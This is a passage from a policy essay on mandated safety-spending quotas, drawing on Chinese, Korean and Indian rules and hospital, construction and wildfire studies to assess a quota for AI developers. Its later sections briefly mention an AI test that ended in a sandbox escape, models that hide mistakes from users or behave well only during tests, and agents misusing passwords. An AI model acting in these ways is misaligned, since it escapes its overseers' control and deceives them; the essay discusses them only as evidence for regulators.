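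### China's safety-production funds

Firms in twelve Chinese industries, from coal mining to fireworks, must set aside money that they may spend only on safety. The scheme began in 2006 with interim measures from the finance ministry and the work-safety regulator, which covered mining, construction, dangerous goods and road transport. The government replaced these measures in 2012. The current version is the finance and emergency-management ministries' *关于印发《企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法》的通知* (2022), a notice on how firms must set aside and use the funds.

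The amount depends on the industry:

| Activity | Amount the firm must set aside |
|---|---|
| Coal mine prone to gas outbursts or rock bursts | 50 yuan per tonne |
| Open-pit coal mine | 5 yuan per tonne |
| Building or railway construction | 3% of project cost |
| Road construction | 1.5% of project cost |
| Passenger transport | 1.5% of last year's revenue |
| Making or storing dangerous goods | 4.5% of last year's revenue up to 10 million yuan, falling in steps to 0.2% of revenue above 1 billion |

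The rates for coal mines rise with the hazard. A mine that produces a million tonnes a year must set aside 50 million yuan if it is prone to gas outbursts, but only 5 million if it is an open pit. A mine with several hazards uses the highest rate that applies. An AI law could similarly require developers to spend a higher share on safety if their models had shown dangerous capabilities.

The rates based on revenue mostly fall as a firm grows. A chemical producer with revenue of 10 million yuan must set aside 4.5% of it, one with 2 billion about 0.47%, and one with 20 billion about 0.23%. Falling rates may make sense if a large plant can protect its workers more cheaply per tonne, but they would be bad for AI, because the largest developers tend to build the most powerful models.

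The ministries list the permitted uses separately for each industry. These uses include gas monitoring, rescue equipment, protective clothing, training, inspections, liability insurance, and rewards for workers who report hazards. Every list ends with "other" spending directly related to safety, which leaves much room for firms and inspectors to disagree about what qualifies.

Firms may not use the fund for their employees' pay or benefits, except for rewards for reporting hazards. This stops a company from giving a manager a safety title and charging his salary to the fund. An AI law could not copy this exclusion, since researchers' pay is a large part of the cost of safety research.

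Firms also may not use the fund for safety equipment the law already requires when they build something new. But they must give priority to meeting legal safety standards and fixing hazards that inspectors have told them to fix, so the fund can pay for much that they would have had to do anyway.

### Setting money aside without spending it

A Chinese firm records its contribution to the fund as a cost and accounts for the fund separately. It needs an invoice, receipt or transfer record for anything it spends. If it spends more than the fund contains, it tops up the fund at the end of the year. Any surplus carries over to the next year.

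The rule is much stricter about setting money aside than about spending it. A firm that spends less than 60% of its required contribution in a year must explain why in writing to the authorities by the end of the following April, with approval from a body such as its board. A firm can stop contributing once its balance reaches three times the previous year's required contribution, until the balance falls below that level.

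Suppose a firm must contribute 10 million yuan a year and spends 6 million. It does not have to explain the underspending, and its balance grows by 4 million a year. After seven and a half years the balance reaches 30 million and the firm can stop contributing. If it spent nothing, it could stop after three years, but it would have to submit a written explanation for each of them.

This flexibility is reasonable for a mine that is saving for an expensive ventilation system. For an AI developer, a growing reserve would mean that safety research was going undone while its models became more powerful. An AI law should therefore count money when the developer spends it and allow only small amounts to carry over.

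The construction rules address a different problem, that a contractor might win work by skimping on safety. Bidders must list the safety cost separately and may not reduce it to compete. The client must pay at least half of it within a month of work starting, and the contractor must return any money left at the end. Because the contractor cannot keep the savings, it has no reason to skimp, but it has an incentive to spend the full amount on anything that qualifies.

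Another provision covers firms with several lines of business. Such a firm applies each line's own rate, but if its accounts cannot separate the lines, it must apply the rate for its largest business to all the revenue involved. A similar rule would help with AI developers that run everything on one pool of chips. The law could presume that all of a developer's compute was for research unless its records showed otherwise, which would give the developer a good reason to keep records.

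Local safety and finance departments inspect firms' safety funds. They can order a firm to correct a violation and punish it under work safety and accounting laws. The copy of the rules in *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* (2023) comes with an inspection form for building companies, which has columns for the amounts firms owed, set aside, spent properly and misused.

Completed forms would show how often inspectors found misuse, but not whether firms that spend more have fewer accidents, because the form has no column for accidents. Drafters can learn a lot from the Chinese rules about how to write a quota, but the rules are not evidence that quotas improve safety.

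### South Korea's construction costs and the 5-5-7 rule

South Korea also reserves money for safety in construction contracts. The client must include a safety and health cost, using a percentage that the labour ministry sets for each type and size of project. The contractor may spend this money only on preventing accidents and illness at work, and the ministry can fine a contractor that spends it otherwise. The quota works partly because the client has paid for something specific and can ask to see what the money bought. An AI developer sets its own safety budget, and its customers rarely know what that budget is.

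Korean financial regulators tried a quota for computer security. After hackers attacked Hyundai Capital, a consumer lender, and Nonghyup, a large cooperative bank, in 2011, regulators introduced the 5-5-7 rule. At least 5% of a financial firm's employees had to work in IT, at least 5% of those had to work in security, and at least 7% of the IT budget had to go to security. A firm that missed a target had to publish its reasons. Regulators let the rule expire at the start of 2020.

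Firms could meet the staff quota with few security workers. A firm with 2,000 employees needed 100 people in IT, but only five of them had to work in security. A developer required to have 5% of its researchers work on safety could similarly comply with a few people, and the rule would not guarantee that anyone listened to them.

After the 5-5-7 rule lapsed, South Korean regulators moved further away from detailed requirements. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 overhaul that cut the rules on electronic finance from 293 to 166 and replaced prescriptive standards with general principles. That August, a hacker broke into Lotte Card, the country's fifth-largest card issuer. In September the company revealed that the personal data of some 3 million customers had leaked, according to Lokmat Times' *Financial regulator in S. Korea calls on credit card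 firms to better protect customer data*.

Critics quickly focused on Lotte Card's security spending. Security's share of the company's IT budget fell from 14.2% in 2020 to 9.0% in 2025, the largest drop among the eight major card companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card's Information Security Budget Share Plunged to 9% Last Year*. Bizhankook reported criticism that MBK Partners, the private equity firm that had bought the company, might have cut security's share to focus on profits.

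Lotte Card's 9.0% was still above the old minimum of 7%. Its IT budget was 107.8 billion won, so the old rule would have required it to spend about 7.5 billion on security. It budgeted 9.7 billion, excluding labour costs. Unless it had too few IT or security staff, the company could have fully complied with the 5-5-7 rule and still suffered the breach.

A company can spend more on security while security's share of its IT budget falls, so a falling share does not prove that the company cut its security spending. If its IT budget doubled from 50 billion won to 100 billion and its security budget rose 27%, from 7.1 billion to 9 billion, security's share would fall from 14.2% to 9%. The same could happen to an AI developer that expanded its safety research quickly and its other research even faster.

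Security's share of the relevant budget also fell at the Bank of Korea, the central bank, from 14.7% in 2021 to 5.8% in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nearly 3,000 Hacking Attempts on Bank of Korea in 5 Years* (2025). The bank had seven cybersecurity staff, one more than in 2018. An attack on its website in December 2024 delayed users' access, but one bank and one card company are far too few cases to show how spending affects security.

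In December 2025, Lee Chan-jin, the head of the Financial Supervisory Service, called Korean firms' security investment "extremely low" even compared with the international average, according to The Korea Times (2025). He thought companies did not fully realize that a breach could bankrupt them. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, which sets financial policy, said card firms had been lax about protecting consumers while concentrating on saving money.

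In July 2026 the regulator suspended part of Lotte Card's business for a month and a half and fined it 5 billion won, about half of its 2025 security budget. The regulator penalized the company for poor security rather than for having a small budget. According to the sanctions notice, *제재내용 공개안* (2026), Lotte Card had failed to protect its online payment system properly between January 2023 and August 2025.

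New laws go further in punishing failure and putting someone in charge without specifying how much a company must spend. *기타정책동향* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm Hwawoo, explains that a company can now be fined up to 10% of its turnover, up from 3%, for the most serious data breaches, such as one affecting at least 10 million people. The chief executive is now ultimately responsible for personal data, and the head of security must be an executive.

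The Korean experience suggests that any AI safety spending quota should come with a duty to have adequate safeguards, so that a developer cannot defend itself after an accident by showing that it spent the required amount. Fines alone would not be enough, since a developer may be unable to pay for the worst accidents.

### A Chinese tax break and relabelled research

Under China's InnoCom programme, firms that spend a large enough share of their sales on research and meet some other conditions pay 15% tax on their profits, instead of the standard 25%. Under rules introduced in 2008, the minimum share was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Before then, it was 5% for all firms, and the standard tax rate was 33%.

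Reaching the threshold sharply reduces a firm's tax. Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan and taxable profits of 100 million, and spends 28 million, or 2.8% of sales, on research. It pays 25 million in tax. If it reported another 2 million of research, it would reach 3% and pay about 15 million. It could fund 2 million of real research and still be about 8 million better off, but it would save more by relabelling 2 million of office costs as research.

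Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied how firms responded, using confidential tax records that cover about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. They plotted how many firms reported each level of research spending. The charts show spikes, which economists call bunching, just above 6% for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large ones. No group has a spike at the other groups' thresholds.

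Large foreign-owned firms provide a good check. Before 2008 they already paid low taxes, so they had little reason to join the programme, and they did not bunch at 3%. They began to do so after the government abolished their special rates.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much research spending firms would have reported without the thresholds by fitting a smooth curve to the firms too far from a threshold to respond. In 2011, among the firms close enough to respond, reported research spending exceeded this estimate by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small ones.

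Chinese firms report research as part of their administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment, which made it possible to check how much of the increase was real. If firms were only doing more research, there would be no reason for their other administrative expenses to fall suddenly at the threshold.

At the 3% threshold, large firms' other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The drops were 1.3% of sales for medium firms and 1.4% for small ones. Other kinds of expense did not drop similarly, and firms did not seem to understate their sales to raise the ratio.

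This is strong evidence of relabelling, but not proof. Some firms might really have cut office costs to pay for research, or started to record research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm chooses between real and relabelled research, fitted it to the data, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. One of them told the Duke Chronicle that firms were "gaming the system a little bit" (*Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018).

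Firms moved expenses from one heading to another even though their accounts were checked. They had to apply for the programme and pass a special audit, and after 2008 the science, finance and tax authorities shared responsibility for certifying them. Inventing an expense was hard because auditors could compare invoices with other companies' records, but relabelling a real one was much easier. A firm that failed to qualify lost the tax break.

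An AI lab could reclassify its shared costs as safety spending in the same way, and a regulator could look for the same pattern in the lab's accounts. If reported safety spending rose by $400 million in a quarter while spending on product engineering fell by the same amount, and nobody had changed jobs, the regulator should ask to see the projects.

An AI regulator could not draw the same charts, however. Chen and colleagues could see the bunching because they had data on hundreds of thousands of firms, and a law on frontier AI might apply to fewer than ten. The regulator would have to inspect each developer closely instead. Their simulations offer some encouragement for this approach. They suggest that when relabelling is easy, a threshold can produce more real research for the money than a tax credit open to everyone, because officials have fewer firms to check and can check them better.

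### India's 2% rule and the floor that became a ceiling

In 2013 India passed a law directing larger companies to spend at least 2% of their profits, averaged over three years, on social causes such as education, health and the environment. It took effect in the financial year that ended in March 2015. It applied to any company with yearly profits above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), and to some others with large sales or net worth.

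The original rule was "comply or explain". Each company had to set up a board committee to plan its social spending, and the board had to ensure that the company either spent the 2% or explained any shortfall. A company that did neither faced a fine of 10,000 rupees plus 1,000 for each further day, or 374,000 rupees (less than $6,000) for a full year. Even for a company at the profit threshold, whose 2% came to 1 million rupees, the fine would have been cheaper than the spending, although the company's officers could be fined too. India has since made the spending compulsory.

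*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016; journal version 2018) found that spending nevertheless rose. The share of companies reporting any social spending increased by about 33 percentage points more among those covered by the law than among the rest. But few companies had disclosed such spending before 2015, and the study treated missing figures as zero, so part of the increase might be better reporting.

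The data are more reliable for India's 100 largest companies, because the securities regulator had made them report their social spending a year before the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 profitable ones:

| Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (bn rupees) | Total, 2015 (bn rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 that had spent less than 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
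| 10 that had spent 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The low spenders added 8.5 billion rupees, but the high spenders cut 3.4 billion, which cancelled 40% of the increase. The shares that companies spent varied widely in 2014, but in 2015 a large group spent almost exactly 2%. Some companies that used to exceed the legal minimum had started treating it as a limit.

Ten companies is a small sample, and the law applied to all 55, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The high spenders might have spent unusually large amounts in 2014 and then returned to normal. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%, at or above the typical share of about 1%. If spending had been returning to normal at all the companies, these should have spent less in 2015, but they spent more.

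They suggest several reasons why generous companies might cut back. These companies may have been spending to stand out. If a company spends 4% while its rivals spend nothing, customers can see the difference. Once the law brings the rivals up to 2%, the company might have to spend far more to look equally exceptional, and may decide it isn't worth it. The companies may also have taken 2% as the official view of what was enough, or lost some of their own motivation once the spending became a duty.

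Later research is less favourable to the law. *How A Mandate Shrunk India Incs Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) reports that the law led companies to reduce their social spending over a five-year period around its introduction. According to Columbia Business School, Tantri's earlier work also found that companies that had previously spent heavily cut back. Economists therefore disagree about whether total spending rose, but both groups found that the law discouraged some of the companies that had been spending the most.

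Most large companies also missed the target at first. Of the 53 with usable records, about a third spent 2% or more, and nearly all the others gave short, often unconvincing explanations for spending less. Some said the rule was new or they could not find enough good causes in time, and several promised to make up the difference later. A developer that fell short of its safety quota could easily say it had not found enough good research projects.

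This effect could do more harm in AI than in charity. Suppose two labs each have a research budget of $12 billion. The careful one spends 15% of it on safety ($1.8 billion) and the careless one 3% ($0.36 billion). A law then sets a minimum of 10%, and both labs move to that level, $1.2 billion. Total safety spending rises from $2.16 billion to $2.4 billion, but the careful lab cuts its safety spending by a third. If that lab has the most powerful models, the law may have increased the danger.

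A legislature could borrow India's "comply or explain" rule and apply it above the minimum. Every developer would publish its safety spending ratio, and its board would have to explain any large fall, even if the developer still met the quota. A careful lab could then cut its spending for a good reason, but its staff and customers would know about the cut. This would be better than forbidding developers to spend a smaller share on safety than they did the year before. A developer that expected such a ban would avoid raising its share voluntarily, since it could never lower it again.

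### The five rules compared

| Rule | What it measures | Who checks | Penalty | What could recur with an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's safety funds | Money set aside per tonne, or as a share of project cost or revenue | Local safety and finance departments | Orders to correct, then legal penalties | Money reserved but not spent |
| South Korea's construction safety cost | Share of project cost | Labour ministry | Fine for misuse | Pressure to cut safety to win business |
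| South Korea's 5-5-7 rule (lapsed) | Shares of staff and of the IT budget | Financial regulators | Publishing the reason for a shortfall | A serious failure at a firm with a large enough budget |
| China's research tax break | Research spending as a share of sales | Science, finance and tax authorities | Loss of the lower tax rate | Relabelling of costs from a neighbouring heading |
| India's 2% rule (original version) | Social spending as a share of average profit | The company's board, through public reports | Small fine for neither spending nor explaining | Careful firms cutting back to the minimum |

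## Whether more safety spending means fewer failures

All five of those rules specify what firms must spend or set aside, but a safety spending ratio is worth having only if the spending prevents harm. If it does, a developer that moves another $1 billion into qualifying safety work will cause less damage than it would have otherwise. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers have to compare different firms or different years, and such comparisons can easily mislead.

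Firms that do dangerous work tend to spend more on safety. Fireworks factories, for example, probably have both bigger safety budgets and more explosions than bakeries. Spending also follows accidents. The Hamilton Project (2024), a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, found that most US electric utilities had not visibly taken even basic steps to keep their equipment from starting wildfires unless they had already caused a serious one. The largest fire-prevention budgets are therefore likely to be at the utilities with the worst wildfire records.

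The worst accidents are also too rare to compare reliably across spending levels. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and a higher spending ratio would cut that to 5%. A study would need about 430 developer-years at each spending level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Ten developers, split evenly between the two levels, would take about 86 years to provide that. Better evidence comes from health care and electricity, where researchers can compare thousands of hospitals or power lines.

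### Security spending in American hospitals

Hospitals in the United States must disclose data breaches, and detailed records exist of their security technology. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson used this information to study 2,386 hospitals. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, their data ran from 2005 to 2009, and they called an investment proactive if a hospital made it before a breach and reactive if it came in response to one. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each kind of investment changes the risk of a breach among hospitals that have not yet had one.

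Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. But proactive investments had less effect when hospitals were under outside pressure to make them. Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investment does more good than compulsory investment.

That result is discouraging for anyone drafting a mandate. One possible reason for it is that a hospital that buys security before it has to may also train its staff well and fix small problems quickly. Some of the apparent benefit of the purchase would then come from good management, which a law cannot require in the way it can require a purchase. But the benefit of proactive investment was larger when measured across a whole state, which suggests that one hospital's security helps protect others. A hospital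 has little reason to pay for its neighbours' protection, so this is an argument for regulation.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that security resources affected compliance and data breaches differently. An AI developer could likewise improve more at passing audits than at preventing accidents.

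The largest of these studies found no general benefit from more security technology. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tracked up to 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013 and matched them to 938 breaches. They measured investment by the number of security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, so a cheap filter counted as much as an expensive system. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach.

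Angst and colleagues explained this by dividing hospitals into substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, and symbolic adopters, which buy it mainly to look responsible. Among symbolic adopters, the odds of a breach grew about 6% a year faster for each additional technology. Among substantive adopters, the growth was too small to distinguish from zero. Symbolic adopters were more likely to be small, old, for-profit, non-teaching hospitals.

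This fits the worry that a developer might fund a safety department and then ignore it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The model sorted hospitals by their pattern of breaches over time, and Angst and colleagues interpreted one pattern as symbolic adoption without observing whether any hospital used its technology properly. By 2013, the model estimated that a symbolic adopter's chance of a breach was almost 38 percentage points higher than a substantive adopter's. Only 121 hospitals, about 2%, had a breach that year. If the model's probabilities were roughly right, no more than about 320 hospitals could have been symbolic adopters, which is a small group on which to base a general theory.

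Hospital size may also explain the link between more security technology and more breaches. Large hospitals have more records to steal and probably own more security technology, and the part of the model that related technology to breaches did not adjust for size. When a hospital chain suffered a breach, the study counted every hospital in the chain as breached. Angst and colleagues checked whether breaches were causing the investment by comparing technology in one year with breaches in later years, and the reverse, and the results hardly changed. They suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers.

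### Safety budgets on building sites

Construction researchers have tested this more directly, using a measure very close to a safety spending ratio. In *Safety Investment and Safety Performance of Building Projects in Singapore*, Feng and Teo divided each project's safety spending by its contract value. The spending included safety staff, training, protective equipment and the time workers spent in safety meetings. They compared this ratio with accident severity, measured as working days lost per million hours worked, on 21 projects. Site managers also rated how hazardous each project was.

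| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety spending ratio and accident severity | −0.339 |
| Hazard level and accident severity | 0.365 |
| Hazard level and safety spending ratio | 0.355 |

Projects that spent a larger share on safety had somewhat less severe accidents, but a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. Hazardous projects also tended to spend more, which would hide some of the benefit. Adjusting for hazard with a standard formula, using the three figures in the table, gives a correlation of −0.54, which would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. So among equally dangerous projects, the ones that spent more seem to have lost fewer days.

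With only 21 projects, a few unusual ones could change the answer. The managers also supplied the cost figures, and the contractors who agreed to take part may have been more careful than the rest. Feng and Teo cite older research that found weak links or none. In one study over 11 years, safety performance was unrelated to spending or even got worse as spending rose.

*Effect of safety investments on safety performance of building projects* (2013) examined 47 completed projects and found that basic safety spending prevented more accidents where the work was more hazardous and where the safety culture was stronger (roughly, where managers and workers took safety more seriously). Where the hazard was low and the safety culture was weak, more spending might not have helped at all. One possible reason is risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more chances.

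Industry totals are harder to interpret. Lu, Cheung and colleagues (2016) note that Hong Kong's construction industry increased its safety investment by 300% over two decades, but its accident rate stopped improving for about ten years. The extra spending may have had no effect, or it may have kept the rate from rising as the work became more difficult.

The hazard result is mildly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that a spending rule would do the most good at the developers with the most dangerous models. The safety culture result is less encouraging, because a regulator can check whether a developer has spent the required amount much more easily than whether its executives listen to the safety staff hired with that money.

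### How much wildfire risk a dollar removes

The best study of the value of safety spending concerns PG&E, the California utility whose gas-safety accounts auditors could not agree on. Its power lines have also started some of the state's worst fires, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with $30 billion of wildfire liabilities. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, compared what it has done since to prevent fires on 25,000 miles of high-risk lines:

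- **Burying lines** keeps trees from touching them, but costs about $3 million a mile.
- **Extra tree clearing** removes all vegetation within 12 feet of a line, for about $250,000 a mile.
- **Fast-trip settings** make existing equipment more sensitive on dangerous days, so that it cuts the power almost immediately when something touches a line. The programme cost about $150 million in 2022.

Warner and colleagues first trained a model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to estimate how likely each circuit was to start one on a given day. They then matched circuits that had extra tree clearing to circuits with almost the same risk that had little or none. They could do this because PG&E had not sent its tree crews to the riskiest lines first, which inspectors had criticized. PG&E had turned on fast-trip settings everywhere by 2022, so they studied those settings by comparing dangerous days before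 and after the change.

Fast-trip settings on power lines cut ignitions from vegetation by an estimated 82% on dangerous days, with an uncertainty range of 67% to 90%. Extra vegetation clearing cut them by an estimated 48%, with a much wider range of 3% to 73%. Warner and colleagues assumed that burying a power line removes the risk entirely.

A rough calculation shows how much the measures differ in what they achieve per dollar. A mile-year here means the risk that one mile of line poses in one year. The cost of fast-trip settings includes about $83 million a year for the power cuts they cause, based on the study's assumptions about what electricity is worth to different customers.

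| Measure | Cost | Reduction in ignitions | Mile-years of risk removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | $9,300 per mile each year | 82% | 88 |
| Burying lines | $3 million per mile | 100% for 40 years | 13 |
| Extra tree clearing | $250,000 per mile | 48%, fading to zero over ten years | 10 |

This leaves out financing costs, rising fire risk and differences between lines. Warner and colleagues included all three when they calculated the cost per building saved from fire, and they ranked the measures in the same order. They also estimate that there would have been 4.5 times as many ignitions in 2022 and 2023 without PG&E's efforts, so safety spending can reduce failures.

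But a rule based on spending would have favoured the less cost-effective measure. Burying 1,000 miles of line would cost $3 billion and remove 40,000 mile-years of risk over four decades. Fast-trip settings remove slightly more risk in two years and cost the utility about $300 million. Under a spending quota, the utility would get ten times as much credit for burying the lines. PG&E already has a reason to prefer expensive projects, because regulators let it earn a return on its capital investments. An AI developer with a quota would have a similar reason to choose a $500 million research programme over a $5 million software change that did more good.

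The study also shows how far a simple comparison can go wrong. In a version of the model that covered all the high-risk circuits, the ones PG&E chose for the most clearing had been starting about 2.8 times as many fires as circuits with little or no clearing. Clearing then cut their fires by 70%, to about 84% of the other circuits' rate. A researcher who compared the two groups only afterwards would have concluded that clearing prevents 16% of fires. (Matching the circuits more closely produced the 48% estimate.)

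The margin of error understates the uncertainty in the fast-trip result, because something else may have changed between the earlier and later years. Fast-trip settings also leave about 18% of the risk in place, so a utility might still want to bury its most dangerous lines.

### What happened when a bank froze its compliance budget

Spending too little can do serious harm. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper programme against it. Its executives had enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which barred budgets from rising from year to year even as profits and risks grew. The IRS, whose investigators worked on the case, says in *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) that the bank postponed and cancelled necessary projects to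 stay within that limit.

The Treasury's financial crimes agency found that TD Bank had knowingly spent about a tenth as much as its peers on preventing money laundering, according to JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN*. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Penalties totaled more than $3.09 billion, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, and regulators also limited how large the bank could grow.

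A spending ratio might have exposed the problem early. If the bank's revenue had grown by 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, a flat compliance budget would have halved as a share of revenue. A regulator that compared the ratio with those of other banks would have seen the gap without examining any transactions.

However, the TD Bank case does not show that a bank with an adequate budget becomes safer by spending more. Prosecutors investigated TD Bank because it had failed, and nobody has compared it with similar banks that spent heavily and failed anyway. Underfunding was also not the only cause. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank intentionally excluded whole types of transaction from monitoring. Executives also wanted to avoid inconveniencing customers, and five employees helped one of the money-laundering networks. FinCEN, the Treasury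 agency, describes an employee who took bribes to open accounts for drug money.

A larger budget would have paid for more monitoring, but executives would still have had to choose to monitor those transactions. The case therefore supports a minimum that keeps safety teams from being severely underfunded, but it is not evidence that raising a developer's safety spending from 15% to 33% of its research budget would reduce accidents.

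### What can be learned from AI developers so far

Nobody can yet run a similar test on AI developers, because they do not publish comparable figures for safety spending. Anthropic's 6% figure covers only one week, and three of the four developers in Glass.ai's count of safety staff disputed the count. Even with perfect figures for four companies, the correlation between spending and accidents would have to be stronger than 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

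With outside safety grades, researchers would have an outcome to study without waiting for accidents. But a grader who gives a developer credit for having a large safety team is partly measuring its spending, so grades and spending would be correlated even if the team achieved nothing. Grades would be more useful to researchers if they depended only on how models behaved in tests the developer had not seen.

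The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to interpret accidents, because it began in OpenAI tests that might count as safety spending. Running more tests in the same weak sandbox would have made an escape more likely. If each test had a 1% chance of ending in an escape, ten tests would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and thirty tests about 26%. A larger budget would have helped only if OpenAI had spent it on better containment.

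OpenAI then moved resources towards safety. A chart of annual figures could show both high safety spending and a serious accident in 2026, and a careless reader might conclude that the spending had failed.

Reorganizations are just as ambiguous. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes a *Financial Times* report that the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, even after the breach. Senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. This could mean that OpenAI was cutting its safety work, as critics feared, or it could bring that work closer to the people who build the models, as Angst and colleagues recommend for hospital security. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what happened to the team's staff, computing power and authority to delay a release.

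AI developers have an advantage over hospitals and utilities because they can repeat an experiment on copies of the same model. A developer could take 20 copies, choose ten at random for additional safety training, and have an outside evaluator test all 20 for a particular failure, such as hiding mistakes from the user. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups would show the effect of the training. Repeating the experiment with two and four times as much compute for the safety training would show how quickly returns diminish. The square-root learning curve in Gan's model is only an assumption about that rate.

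Such an experiment can measure only failures that somebody has thought to test for. A model might also learn to behave well only during the test. And the experiment would not measure failures caused by a badly configured sandbox, because those come from how people set up the test rather than from the model.

### Judging developers before an accident happens

The case for regulating spending despite this uncertainty is that waiting for results may be worse. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer three times as dangerous still has a 74% chance. A regulator therefore learns very little from ten clean years about which developer it is dealing with, and after a catastrophe the information comes too late. The regulator can, however, check safety spending each year without waiting for a failure.

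This is a reasonable argument, but it works only if spending is a better guide to danger than anything else a regulator could observe. The wildfire study points to a better guide by counting ignitions instead of large fires. PG&E recorded 4,266 ignitions from 2015 to 2023, and only 4.5% grew into fires of more than 10 acres, so Warner and colleagues had about 22 times as many events to learn from. For AI, the equivalent would be near misses, such as a model that tries to escape its sandbox and fails, or a monitor that catches an agent using a password it should not have.

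Counts of near misses can also mislead, because a developer that looks harder will find more of them. Suppose a careful developer detects 80 of its 100 near misses and a careless one detects 20 of 200. The careless developer would report a quarter as many near misses despite having twice as many. Punishing developers for high counts would encourage them to stop looking. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of tests and monitored hours along with the number of incidents, and send its own testers to see how many planted failures each developer catches.

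A legislature that adopts a spending ratio could require developers to collect this evidence from the start. Developers would report near misses and spending under the same headings, and set aside a small part of their quota for randomized experiments like the one with 20 copies. If a kind of work repeatedly did not reduce the failures it was meant to prevent, the regulator could stop counting it toward the quota. Research on dangers that no current model shows would need an exemption, since no experiment could yet measure its benefit.

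## Effects on competition, entry and speed

A developer that wanted to spend more on safety might welcome a law requiring every leading developer to do so, because if it acted alone, it would fall behind rivals that kept their money in capability research. This is the main economic argument for a common floor, a minimum ratio that binds all leading developers. Economists have recently studied the argument with models of competing labs, and it holds up better for a limit on speed than for a minimum level of safety spending.

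### The penalty for caution

Take two equally good labs competing for a market worth $100 billion. Each can be careful or rush. The chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 10% if both are careful, 20% if one rushes and 30% if both do. A lab that rushes beats a careful rival 70% of the time. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. One lab can then expect to earn:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
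|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | $45bn | $24bn |
| Lab rushes | $56bn | $35bn |

Whatever the rival does, the lab expects $11 billion more if it rushes. Both therefore rush and expect $35 billion each, although they could expect $45 billion each if both were careful. A law that required care would leave both better off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago gives this as one reason AI companies might sincerely ask for industry-wide rules while racing each other.

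The result depends on how much rushing raises a lab's chance of winning. If a lab that rushed beat a careful rival only 55% of the time, it would expect $44 billion, less than the $45 billion it could expect if both were careful. In that case, neither lab would need a law to make it slow down.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what the opponent did. But the game was short, each player's risk was private, and the main findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned.

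Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his single-lab model to three labs. Each chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and otherwise a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

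N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, 7.5%, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain, one half. For three labs, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If the labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay that lowered the hazard by only 0.25%, because delaying everyone doesn't change any lab's odds of winning the prize.

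| What the labs do | Compute used for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One cuts capability research to 5% | 44% at the other two | 65% |
| All three cut it to 5% | 5% | 40% |
| All three choose the share that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves 28% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three labs. This supports a common rule, but the rule in the table limits capability research and does not regulate safety spending. The risks again start from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% and are not forecasts. Gan also chose κ so that the racing labs would put 50% of their compute into capability research, so the model cannot prove that competition makes real labs go so fast.

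### Safer methods and faster labs

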